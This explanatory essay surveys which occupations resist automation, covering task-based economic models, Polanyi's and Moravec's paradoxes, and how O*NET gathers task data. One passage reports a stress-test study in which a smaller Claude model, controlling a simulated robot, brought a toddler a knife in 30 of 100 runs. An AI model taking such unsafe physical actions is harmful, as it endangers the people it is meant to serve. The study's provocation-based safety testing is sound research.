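# Which occupations are most resistant to automation, and how task-based models rank them

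## What makes an occupation hard to automate

Automation means that a machine does work that a person did before. It usually takes over only some of an occupation's tasks, so economists who want to know which occupations will last look at the tasks within each one. An occupation is hard to automate, or resistant, when people keep most of its tasks because no machine can do them, a machine would cost more, customers refuse it, or the law forbids it.

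People worried about machines taking jobs long before computers existed. The MIT economist David Autor (2014) begins *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* with the Luddites, English textile artisans who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, and then turns to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 expected a fifteen-hour working week within a hundred years. Yet the share of Americans in work rose over the twentieth century as women moved into paid jobs. In a February 2014 poll of leading economists, 88 per cent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. However, they were judging past automation, before the arrival of today's language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can write, answer questions and produce working code.

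### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work, such as grading homework or keeping thirty children in order. A job is one person's post, such as teaching the class of eight-year-olds at a particular school, with that school's timetable and pay. An occupation is the category that includes all such jobs, in this case "primary-school teachers". Economists treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, but that bundle is an average. A model built on occupations therefore misses differences between jobs, such as one teacher running the choir while another looks after the computers.

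Automation happens to individual tasks. If software grades the homework and nobody looks at the result, the school has automated grading. If the software suggests marks and comments, and the teacher corrects them and decides, the teacher is still doing the task with a machine's help, which economists call augmentation. The border is fuzzy, since a teacher might approve every suggested mark without reading it, but it is possible to count each kind of use roughly. In the first paper of its Economic Index, in early 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classified 57 per cent of Claude use as augmentation and 43 per cent as automation. Those figures cover only the users of an early version of one product.

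Exposure is the extent to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Software exposure covers programs such as language models, and robot exposure covers physical work. Teachers rate as partly exposed to software. In an example Anthropic used in March 2026, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

A high exposure score is not a forecast of job losses. The score includes tasks where the machine only helps, and even full automation of one task can make the remaining ones more valuable. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) gives this as a main reason why two centuries of machinery have not eliminated most jobs. Automation substitutes for labour, but it also complements labour and raises output, which can increase the demand for workers. A school that automates homework grading might hire fewer teachers, or it might keep them all and give each child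 more attention, and the exposure score would be the same in either case.

### Four questions about a task

Whether a task passes from a person to a machine depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Can a machine do the task?
2. Is the machine cheaper than the person?
3. Do customers accept the machine?
4. Does the law allow it?

One "no" is enough to leave the task with a person, at least for the time being.

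Whether a machine can do a task depends on where the work is done and how well it must be done. A robot that sorts parcels in a building designed around it may be useless on a building site, and software that drafts a good letter nine times in ten may be fine for advertising but unacceptable for a court. Economic models usually assign a task to whichever of worker or machine does it more cheaply, so the same robot can be profitable where wages are high and lose money where they are low. Customers also differ in how readily they accept machines. Some refuse them outright, others will take them at a discount, and a few prefer them. The law can also reserve a task for people however well a machine performs it. In most places, for example, only a licensed clinician may sign a prescription.

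Studies of robots and of software both find that machines can do far more than they actually do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), a study of the American economy, estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. Besides price, it lists capabilities, preferences and regulations as barriers.

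According to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, language models could in theory do 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but actual use of Claude covered only 33 per cent. That figure understates overall AI use because people also use other products, but market share alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Fortune (2026), reporting on the study, pointed to legal constraints and the need for human review as reasons.

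The barriers to automating an occupation change at different speeds. What software can do has changed from one year to the next, while licensing rules can stand for decades. Two occupations may therefore look equally safe today even though one is protected by a technical limit that engineers are working to remove and the other by a habit or law that engineers can't change.

### Polanyi's paradox

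For most of the computer era, whether a computer could do a task depended on whether anybody could write down the steps. A conventional program is a list of instructions, so the programmer has to understand every step of the work. Autor gives the example of payroll, which clerks once did by a fixed procedure and computers now do by nearly the same one. In 2003, he, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used the term "routine tasks" for work that follows an exhaustive set of rules, whether or not it is dull. Multiplying large numbers is routine in this sense, but tidying a wardrobe is not, because nobody can list the rules for deciding what goes where.

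Once a task was in code, the falling price of computing made it cheap to automate. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Computers therefore took over much of bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work, which paid near the middle of the wage scale. Employment grew among higher-paid managers and professionals and among lower-paid cleaners and care workers, whose tasks were hard to turn into rules.

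Autor explained resistance to automation with a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's own example was the skill of driving, which schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace. People recognise a friend's face or sense that a conversation is going badly without being able to say how. Autor used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the problem this tacit knowledge creates for programmers, who cannot program a machine to follow rules they cannot state.

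Learning systems have weakened the paradox because programmers no longer have to supply the rules. To recognise cats, for example, a machine goes through many labelled pictures and adjusts itself until its guesses are right, without anyone having to describe a cat. Autor anticipated this in 2014, when he described machines that infer from human examples the rules people apply without understanding them, but he thought the obstacles to replacing people in work needing judgment and common sense remained immense. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) credited AI with the capacity to combine information and rules with acquired experience to support decisions, which is close to what he had earlier thought so hard to automate.

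The paradox now applies more narrowly. Learning systems need examples, and much tacit knowledge leaves none. Thousands of graded essays are available to train a machine, but nobody has a comparable record of the moments when experienced teachers notice that a class is about to stop listening, or of what they do about it.

Where the records do exist, progress has been fast. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, were working six interactive hours for every hour worked by employees. The company was also producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds the technology and has rearranged its work around it. Even there, people have become the constraint, since reading everything their agents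 produce would take non-technical staff half the working week.

### Moravec's paradox

The same software is much less capable when it has to move objects. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that abstract reasoning, which people find hard, can be easier for a machine than seeing, walking and handling objects, which people do without effort. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, implies that work needing little schooling is not necessarily the easiest to automate.

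*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) presents one evolutionary explanation in a form that economists can use. Natural selection refined grasping and balance over an immense period but had very little time to refine mathematics. Skills refined for that long vary little between people, so almost any adult without a disability can pick up an egg. Ability at mathematics or chess varies enormously, which suggests that the typical human brain is far from the limit of what is possible and that a machine can overtake it with comparatively modest resources. On this view, wide variation in human performance suggests that a task is easy to automate.

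Schaal combined this clue with three others, including the amount of digital data available and the need for tacit knowledge, and had language models rate about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Because the ranking comes from applying the theory to each task, not from observing machines attempt the work, it cannot by itself show that the theory is right.

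In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them roboticists, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, one team with Claude's help and one without. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later gave most of the same work to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which ran with almost no human help. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, the model took under 10 minutes, compared with 181 for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Those tasks mostly involved connecting to sensors and writing software.

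The model's program could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards home, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People steering by hand had managed this after some practice. The human teams' own programs had also failed at this step, though a colleague with more robotics experience eventually wrote one that worked. Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that the model could do the same with more time and supporting software. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the model's lag behind people on this task is permanent.

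Outside the laboratory, too, robots do best where their surroundings change little. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robots for the research institute Epoch AI, found warehouse robots that pick items with better than 99 per cent reliability. The closest any robot came to assembling flat-pack furniture was positioning planks of a single type while a person drove in the screws. The survey identifies the main obstacle as poor transfer, meaning that robots struggle with objects or rooms they did not encounter in training. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, though that matters less for a machine that can work twenty hours a day.

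Manual work is hard to automate partly because no record of hands at work compares to the internet text that language models learned from. Good judgment in text also does not reliably carry over to controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five recent Claude models in everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then at the controls of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but at the controls they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figure does not show how often such things would happen in a real house. They also collected decades of predictions that household robots were about to arrive. Nearly all have been too early so far, but the researchers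 believe the robots are now on their way, partly because general-purpose models have begun to beat specialised ones at handling objects.

### Three test cases

Hairdressing is especially hard for a machine to do because it involves using sharp blades close to a moving client, on hair that differs from one head to the next. In fine-dining service, the question is more whether customers would accept a machine. A tablet can take an order and a wheeled robot can carry a plate, but guests at an expensive restaurant are partly paying for attention. Acceptance matters even more in reality television, where people appear on screen as themselves. Software can generate a face and a voice, but viewers may lose interest once they know that nobody was really there.

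## How economic models assign tasks to people or machines

Economists first modelled automation by sorting tasks into those a computer can do and those it cannot. They later added the machine's price, customers' preferences and the links between tasks in the same job. An occupation can look resistant in one of these models and exposed in another.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane classified tasks as routine if they followed rules and non-routine otherwise, and as cognitive or manual depending on whether they mainly needed the mind or the hands. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks of both kinds and to make people more productive at non-routine cognitive tasks, such as managing staff or arguing a legal case. They expected little effect on non-routine manual tasks, such as cleaning a room. American data from 1960 to 1998 broadly fitted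 these predictions, with the industries that computerised fastest moving furthest away from routine work. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, credit this classification with organising a generation of labour economics.

Hairdressing, fine-dining service and reality television each contain several tasks, which fall in different parts of the grid:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
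|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Booking a salon appointment; adding up a restaurant bill | Working out what a client will like; reading the mood of a table; performing unscripted on camera |
| **Manual** | Washing plates | Cutting a fringe; serving soup in a crowded room |

In 2003, the main tasks of all three occupations would have looked safe from automation. Learning systems have since made non-routine cognitive work much less safe. Cutting hair is still hard for a machine, but the grid puts it in the same cell as wiping down a table.

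*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) uses finer categories, grading each task from 0 to 4 on cognitive complexity, physical difficulty, and legal or professional restrictions. The top two physical grades differ in whether the worker could stop for five seconds without anything going wrong. A hairdresser usually can, which would put cutting hair in the second-highest grade. A waiter carrying four plates through a swing door may not be able to. A computer-generated reality performer needs no body, so the physical grade would be zero, and few laws or professional rules prevent its use. If producers keep hiring people, the most likely reason is that viewers want to watch them, which none of the three scales measures.

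### The cost rule

Later models stopped fixing in advance which tasks machines can do. *Automation and New Tasks*, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), arranges the tasks that go into a product along a line, from those at which machines do best compared with people to those at which people do best compared with machines. Current technology sets a limit somewhere on this line. People do the tasks beyond the limit because no machine can do them at any price. Either people or machines can do the remaining tasks, and the firm picks whichever costs less per unit.

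Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and does a task ten times in that hour, which comes to $2.00 a unit. A machine costs $12 an hour and manages only eight units, or $1.50 each. The machine is slower, but it gets the task. If the worker earned $14 an hour, each unit would cost $1.40 and the worker would keep it. In symbols, the machine gets the task when

R / m < W / l

where R is the machine's hourly cost, W is the hourly wage, and m and l are the units that the machine and the worker produce in an hour.

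A task can stay with people because no machine can do it, or because the machines that can do it cost too much to be worth using, as with robots that fold laundry faster than a human cleaner. In the first case, a technical advance could quickly change who does the task. In the second, a more capable machine makes no difference until it also costs less per unit of output.

R also includes development costs. A haircutting machine that cost $10 million to develop would add $100 to the cost of each haircut if it did 100,000 of them, but only $1 if it did ten million. A task is therefore cheaper to automate when many customers want it done the same way.

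### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects on the demand for workers when a machine takes over a task. The displacement effect directly reduces demand because people no longer do the task, and a smaller share of the firm's income goes to labour. The productivity effect increases demand because cheaper production can lower prices and raise sales, which creates more work in the tasks that people still do.

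The work a machine displaces and the savings it produces need not balance. If a firm needs 1,000 units a day from workers who cost $2.00 a unit, a machine that costs $1.95 a unit removes 100 hours of work a day and saves the firm $50. A machine that costs $0.50 a unit removes the same 100 hours but saves $1,500, which leaves far more to pass on to customers. Machines like the first, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies", are the worst kind for workers because they displace as much work but save little.

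Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, point out that if costs change smoothly, a firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing and every machine may be "so-so" at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year in their US data. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, their productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the percentage is rough.

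Acemoglu and Restrepo's third effect, which they call reinstatement, comes from new tasks at which people have the advantage. In their model it always raises the demand for labour. They infer from industry data, without observing the tasks themselves, that American employment grew more slowly over the three decades before 2019 because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened and productivity grew more slowly.

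Jones and Tonetti leave out new tasks. In their model, farmers have always tilled the soil, and only the method has changed, from hand tools to an ox and plough to a tractor steered by satellite. This choice affects forecasts because a model without new tasks omits one way that demand for human work can recover. Even when new tasks appear, they may go to a different occupation from the one that lost the old ones. A salon receptionist who loses work to booking software, for example, may not be able to do the new job of maintaining it.

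### Adding a human premium

The cost rule holds only if customers do not care who does the work. If they do, the firm has to compare profits as well as costs. Suppose customers will pay $0.80 more when a person does the task. The worker in the earlier example costs $2.00 a unit but brings in an extra $0.80, so the net cost is $1.20, and the firm will use a machine only if it costs less than that. A machine that costs $1.50 would do the task if customers were indifferent, but here the firm keeps the worker.

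This protection has limits:

- **Cheaper machines.** If the machine's cost falls by 10 per cent a year, it goes from $1.50 to $1.35, then $1.22, then $1.09. The worker loses the task in the third year.
- **Higher wages.** If the worker's cost rises to $2.40 while the premium stays at $0.80, the threshold rises to $1.60 and the $1.50 machine wins at once.
- **Divided customers.** If only half the customers will pay the extra, a firm that can sell two versions will use the machine for everybody else.
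- **Customers who prefer machines.** Somebody who would pay $0.30 to avoid dealing with a person raises the threshold to $2.30.

If customers pay extra for a person, that premium protects the worker from any fall in the machine's price only if it at least covers the worker's whole cost. If the worker costs $2.10 and customers pay $2.10 extra, the firm would keep the worker even if the machine were free. Researchers try to measure such premiums in experiments.

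The cost comparison should also include risk. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) add the expected cost of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation to the machine's side, and the expected cost of mistakes, absence and staff turnover to the worker's side. Suppose the machine costs $1.10 a unit but ruins one unit in fifty, at a cost of $10 each time. Those failures add an average of $0.20 a unit, bringing the machine's total to $1.30, so the worker keeps the task if their total is lower. The researchers have not tested this theoretical result on real firms.

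### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind thinks some paid work would remain even if machines could do every economically useful task better than any person, and he gives three reasons.

Comparative advantage is a general equilibrium limit on automation. Suppose a machine can produce 100 reports or ten haircuts in an hour, and a person can produce one report or five haircuts. The machine is better at both. But if machines are scarce enough to cost $100 an hour, a machine haircut costs $10, and a person can compete while earning up to $50 an hour. It then makes sense to use the machines for reports and leave haircuts to people.

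Susskind accepts that comparative advantage can leave people with tasks to do but wages too low to live on. If machines become so plentiful that an hour of machine time costs $1, and a machine haircut costs ten cents, a person who gives five haircuts an hour must work for 50 cents an hour or less to match that price.

Preference limits are another form of the human premium. Susskind finds several sources for them. People may admire an object because a person made it, enjoy watching human achievement, or want somebody who actually feels for them. His best evidence is chess, because people still wanted to watch other people play after machines became better at it. A computer beat the world champion in 1997 and machines have improved since, yet by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since 1972.

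However, a chess match between people is a different product from a perfect game, and in most markets customers also want the result. Susskind doubts that anyone would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became, which implies that few people would pay an unlimited premium for human work. Tastes may also shift, and some people may come to prefer work because a machine did it.

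Moral limits apply where people think a human ought to do the task, as many do about sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon. Where society enforces such a view, the task goes to a person however cheap the machine is. How long the limit lasts depends on the reason for it. Someone who wants human judges because they make fewer mistakes should accept machines once machines make fewer, but someone who thinks only a person may judge a person has no such reason to change their mind. Almost nobody has moral objections to automating haircuts, cooking or television, so workers in those fields depend on being cheaper than machines or on customers preferring people.

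### Bottleneck tasks

All these rules consider tasks one at a time, but in most jobs the tasks depend on one another. Suppose a worker makes a product by doing ten six-minute tasks, and software then does nine of them instantly. The worker still needs six minutes for the last task, so output rises from one unit an hour to ten. Improving the software's work on the other nine tasks can't raise output further. If the worker also has to spend a minute checking each automated task, a unit takes fifteen minutes and output rises only to four units an hour.

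The last task is a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti build the idea into a model of the whole economy, in which extra output from one task is a poor substitute for output from another. In one simple version of their formula, with two tasks,

1 / Y = 1 / A + 1 / B

where Y is total output and A and B are the amounts of each task. If both are 10, output is 5. Raise A a hundredfold to 1,000 and output is 9.9. Make A infinite and it is 10, the amount of B, and it goes no higher.

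How long such bottlenecks will last is disputed. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive around 2060, once the last bottlenecks have gone. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gulf between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously economists take these constraints. In the faster scenario, workers in bottleneck tasks could lose their advantage within their careers.

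In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production to a single job. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, so automating some of them frees time for the rest.

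In a model that multiplies the quality of each task to get output, a teacher who grades and teaches at quality 1 produces an output of 1 × 1 = 1. If software takes over the grading at quality 0.6, the teacher has twice as long for lessons, which doubles teaching quality to 2 in the model. Output rises to 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, even though the software grades worse than the teacher did. If the software graded at quality 0.4, output would fall to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

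For a job with n tasks, of which a machine does k at quality q, output is

q^k × (T / (n − k))^(n − k)

where T is the quality the worker would reach by spending all the available time on one task. With ten tasks, the first is easy to hand over: a machine raises output if it does the task at just 39 per cent of the worker's original quality. The last is much harder. By then the worker is spending all day on it, so a machine would need ten times the original quality to match the result. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that scores which simply add up the exposed tasks overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another, and that partial automation can raise the worker's pay.

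The result depends on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. This may hold for preparing lessons, up to a point, but a three-hour haircut is not three times as good as a one-hour haircut.

A bottleneck does not protect the number of jobs either. If ten people each make one unit an hour and automation lets each make ten, the firm keeps everybody only if customers buy ten times as much. Few people would get ten times as many haircuts, for example, because they had become cheap. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay co-written by the economist Alex Imas, ties the effect on employment to the elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly sales respond to price. When automation lowers prices, employment rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

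### Messy jobs and redesigned work

Imas and his co-author add that firms have most to gain from automating jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. The firm saves the whole wage bill if that was the last task done by a person, but it still needs the worker if nineteen others remain. The two researchers therefore worry more about truck drivers, whose exposure to AI software looks low, than about management consultants, whose exposure looks high.

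The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu reach a similar conclusion in their book *Messy Jobs*. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) reports their distinction between clean and messy jobs. A clean job is one repeated task whose result is easy to check. Garicano's example is also truck driving, since other people load the truck and plan the route. In a messy job, the tasks depend on one another. For example, a bank's relationship manager researches a small firm's finances and then meets its owner. AI can do the research, but the manager needs to know it well to handle the meeting. Their test is whether the rest of the job can still be done when one task is removed.

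Their other example is the radiologist, who reads scans but also takes responsibility for the diagnosis, discusses treatment and trains colleagues. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists. In a talk at Princeton, Garicano noted that the speciality is now among the best paid in medicine and is hiring at record levels. That fits the theory, but growing demand for scans or laws that require a doctor's signature could also explain it.

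Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that links between tasks matter. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, they found that the steps AI carries out tend to be consecutive, and that AI does less of a job when the steps it could do are scattered among steps it cannot. Each handover between person and machine takes time, so three suitable steps may be worth automating if they come in a row but not if they are spread across a day.

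But the links between tasks that hold a job together can also hide how close it is to disappearing. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford, models workers who do some tasks partly because the practice makes them better at others. Automating the first few of these linked tasks has little effect, because workers keep doing them to maintain their skills. Automating the rest has a much larger effect. Employment in an occupation could therefore barely change for years as software improves, then drop suddenly.

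The protection fails most clearly when the machine can link the tasks itself. Gupta and Kumar imagine AI agents that close a company's monthly accounts at 80 per cent of a human bookkeeper's quality, with one reviewer to catch the errors of fifty agents. Such a firm would have little reason to keep its bookkeepers for the remaining 20 per cent of the work. The mechanism is plausible because an agent that retains what it found in the accounts does not need a person to pass it on to the next step.

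A job can also disappear because somebody rebuilds the service without it. *The Threshold Effect*, a commentary on an essay by David Oks, discusses his account of American bank tellers. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' tasks, but the branch survived and the tellers did other things. Then the iPhone made it unnecessary to visit the branch. The tellers' remaining tasks were still hard to automate, but fewer customers needed them. Similarly, some firms abroad have built warehouses that run almost without people, instead of buying robots to copy each worker's movements in an old building.

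Redesigning jobs takes effort, which protects some of them for a time. Garicano and Paul Heaton studied American police departments that installed crime-mapping computers in the 1990s and 2000s. Crime rates improved only where chiefs also changed how they deployed officers and held commanders responsible for results. If AI follows the same pattern, the firms that reorganise jobs will gain most, and combining several tasks in one job will protect workers least in those firms.

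Workers who keep their jobs after some tasks are automated may still earn less. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that employers pay for whole jobs rather than separate tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to split a job up. According to Owens, they found that productivity rises most when firms split jobs, but that wages can fall as the people who did the automated task crowd into the remaining work. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, likewise find large and uneven changes in earnings when the mix of tasks in a job shifts. For example, when software takes over grading, teachers hired for their excellent lessons gain and those valued for careful grading lose.

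Seniority can matter as well. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that automation tends to split a job when the machine has standard connections that anybody can use, and to widen it when running the machine requires the knowledge of the person already doing the job. In some cases the senior job survives by absorbing a task that a junior used to do, and the junior job disappears. For example, a hair stylist who uses a machine to wash clients' hair keeps the clients, but the apprentice who used to do the washing loses a way into the trade.

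The three test cases differ in how easily their tasks can be separated. Expensive restaurants already divide service among hosts, waiters, wine specialists and people who only carry plates, so an owner could replace the plate carriers without disturbing the rest. Salons separate washing from cutting, but a stylist who has just talked to the client is better placed to cut the hair. The reality performer's job, appearing on camera, is close to a single task. It nearly meets Garicano's definition of a clean job, except that it is difficult to check what makes a good performance. He lists regulation, growing demand and a premium for humanness as factors that can save a clean job, and the performer depends almost entirely on the premium.

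## What occupational surveys record about tasks

Task models require data on which tasks make up an occupation and how much time people spend on each. Most researchers who study AI's effect on occupations take this data from O*NET, which the US Department of Labor has updated continuously since 2001. O*NET describes the average worker in each occupation. Other surveys cover fewer tasks but keep each worker's answers separate, so they show how much people with the same job title differ.

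### How O*NET gathers its ratings

RTI International, the research organisation that runs the survey for the government, usually finds workers through their employers. It draws a random sample of workplaces from a list of about 18 million. It concentrates on industries where the occupation is common, because employers were mostly annoyed by questions about jobs they were unlikely to have, such as bricklayers in hospitals. A contact at each workplace lists the employees in the chosen occupations, and RTI picks some at random, taking at most eight from one occupation and 20 overall.

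Each worker receives a list of the occupation's tasks and one of three longer questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or working conditions. O*NET aims for 20 replies to each questionnaire but accepts as few as 15. Because all three groups rate the same tasks, an occupation's task ratings normally come from at least 45 people, even in occupations with millions of workers. With 15 to 25 replies, the typical margin of error on a five-point rating is about plus or minus 0.6, so ratings of 3.5 and 4.0 may not really differ.

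This method works badly for occupations that are small, new or scattered across many industries, so RTI asks experts about those instead, often finding them through the membership lists of professional associations. An expert must have done the job for at least a year, have five years' experience doing, teaching or supervising it, and have had some contact with it in the past six months. By the end of 2022, RTI had completed 553 occupations this way, with about 27 experts for each.

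Since 2001, 68 per cent of eligible workplaces and 63 per cent of selected employees have taken part in the survey, but in 2020–2022 the rates were only 39 and 48 per cent. Together, the recent rates mean that fewer than one in five of the workers the survey could have reached replied. RTI weights the answers to correct for differences in region, industry and employer size, but weighting can't correct for anything that wasn't measured, such as whether the busiest people are less likely to reply.

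O*NET's questionnaires for workers leave out skills and abilities, such as finger dexterity. Trained analysts have traditionally rated those from written information about the occupation, so O*NET's dexterity scores come largely from people who don't do the job.

By May 2023, O*NET had published survey data for 853 occupations and updated 738 of them more than once (O*NET, 2024). Its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page shows 100 occupations refreshed in a single release in 2021. At one such release a year, updating all 900 or so occupations would take nine years. Some entries may therefore describe work as it was before language models were in use.

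### The scales, and one task record

Workers surveyed for O*NET mark whether each task is part of their job. For each task that is, they choose one of seven frequency categories, from "once a year or less" to "hourly or more", and rate its importance from 1 to 5. A task's relevance is the percentage of workers who say it is part of their job. O*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* defines a core task as one with a relevance of at least 67 per cent and an average importance of at least 3. All others are supplemental.

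Because of the skip rule, only people who do a task rate its importance. A task that one in ten workers does can still score 4.8, so an importance rating means little without the relevance figure.

A separate scale, called level, runs from 0 to 7 and applies to knowledge, skills, abilities and broad work activities, but not to tasks. It measures how much of something a job needs. Speaking is important to both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it. O*NET OnLine converts both scales to a range of 0 to 100 with the formula

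S = 100 × (O − L) / (H − L)

where O is the original rating and L and H are the lowest and highest possible ratings. An importance of 3 becomes 50, and a level of 5 becomes 71. On the converted scale, lawyers score 70 for speaking and paralegals 54, while arguing a case before the Supreme Court would rate 85.

The entry for registered nurses on O*NET OnLine has 27 tasks, one of which is giving patients medicines and watching for side effects. In O*NET's *Task Ratings* file, the record for that task has these fields:

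| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Occupation code and title | 29-1141.00, Registered Nurses |
| Task number and statement | An identifying number; "Administer medications to patients and monitor patients for reactions or side effects" |
| Scale | Importance, relevance or frequency |
| Frequency category | 1 to 7, in the frequency rows only |
| Value | Average rating for importance; a percentage for relevance and frequency |
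| Sample size | Number of people behind the value |
| Standard error and 95 per cent bounds | How far chance could have moved the value |
| Low-precision flag | Y or N |
| Date | Month and year of the last update |
| Source | For example, workers or occupation experts |

Each task has nine rows, one for importance, one for relevance and one for each of seven frequency categories. If 50 nurses reply and 45 of them give medicines, the relevance row for that task shows 90 per cent. If 18 of the 45 do it daily and 27 several times a day, the rows for those two frequencies show 40 and 60 per cent, and the other five frequency rows show zero.

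### From task statements to hours of work

Nearly every task statement belongs to a single occupation, which makes occupations hard to compare. O*NET therefore links the statements to about 2,000 detailed work activities, shorter phrases that several occupations can share. The nursing task about medicines links to one activity for giving medicines and another for monitoring patients during treatment. Researchers can then rate an activity once and apply the rating wherever it occurs.

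Even these activities mix different kinds of work. In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) used several language models to split 1,961 of them into 15,817 steps, about eight each. In their example, a plumber repairing a burst pipe also takes down the address, calms the customer and collects payment. About a third of all the steps were generic, such as reviewing or documenting something, and appear in every occupation. No worker has rated the steps.

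O*NET has no data on how long a task takes. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate each task's share of working time from its frequency instead. They turn the categories into yearly counts, with "daily" as 260 times and "several times a day" as 780. For the imaginary nurses, the average is

0.9 × (0.4 × 260 + 0.6 × 780) ≈ 515 times a year

If the counts for all 27 tasks add up to 5,150, giving medicines accounts for 10 per cent of the total. Across occupations, the three largest tasks make up about 31 per cent of the work on average, and the five largest 46 per cent.

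Calculating shares of work from how often tasks occur assumes that every occurrence takes the same time. For farm labour contractors, the method assigns 24 per cent of the work to supervising crews and 6 per cent to directing and transporting them to the fields, although a single drive might take an hour. Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by making non-routine tasks twice as long as routine ones, and the original shares still explained 86 per cent of the variation in the new ones. When they made non-routine tasks five times as long, the figure fell to 56 per cent. The shares are good enough to identify an occupation's main tasks, but I would not trust small differences between them.

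Many researchers weight tasks by importance ratings instead of frequency-based shares, or count core tasks twice, and the choice can reverse a finding. Occupations that concentrate on a few tasks pay more than others with similar workers when the analysis uses frequency-based shares, but less when it uses importance weights.

### Surveys of individual workers

O*NET publishes only occupation-wide figures, partly to protect respondents. If half the clerks in an occupation greeted visitors and the other half processed forms, O*NET would show 50 per cent for each task. It would show the same figures if half the clerks did both tasks and the other half did neither. Software that processes forms is a much bigger threat to a clerk who only processes forms than to one who also greets visitors.

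Surveys that keep each person's answers together can distinguish these cases. Interviewers for the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which covers several dozen mostly rich countries, ask people how often their work involves tasks such as reading manuals, persuading others or using their hands with skill. In Germany, two federal institutes run an employment survey of about 20,000 workers about every six years. Respondents say whether they often, sometimes or never do activities such as repairing things, caring for people, and serving or preparing food.

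People with the same job title give quite different answers about their tasks. Gao and Huang cite earlier studies whose estimates of how many occupations machines could take over fell sharply once researchers allowed for these differences. Job requirements also vary within an occupation. In 2022, employers required a bachelor's degree for 49.1 per cent of registered nurses and previous work experience for 49.2 per cent, according to *Registered nurses*, a fact sheet from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

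Surveys of individual workers capture variation between them but record less detail about their tasks, because everyone answers the same short list of questions. The answers can show that a hairdresser works with her hands all day but not that she cuts fringes. Researchers who want both detail and variation have to combine sources or run their own survey.

### What workers want automated

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) ran one such survey at Stanford between January and May 2025 for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Their database, WORKBank, contains answers from 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 O*NET tasks, all of which a person can do on a computer. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do all of it, from 1 for "not at all" to 5 for "entirely". Before answering,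 they had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

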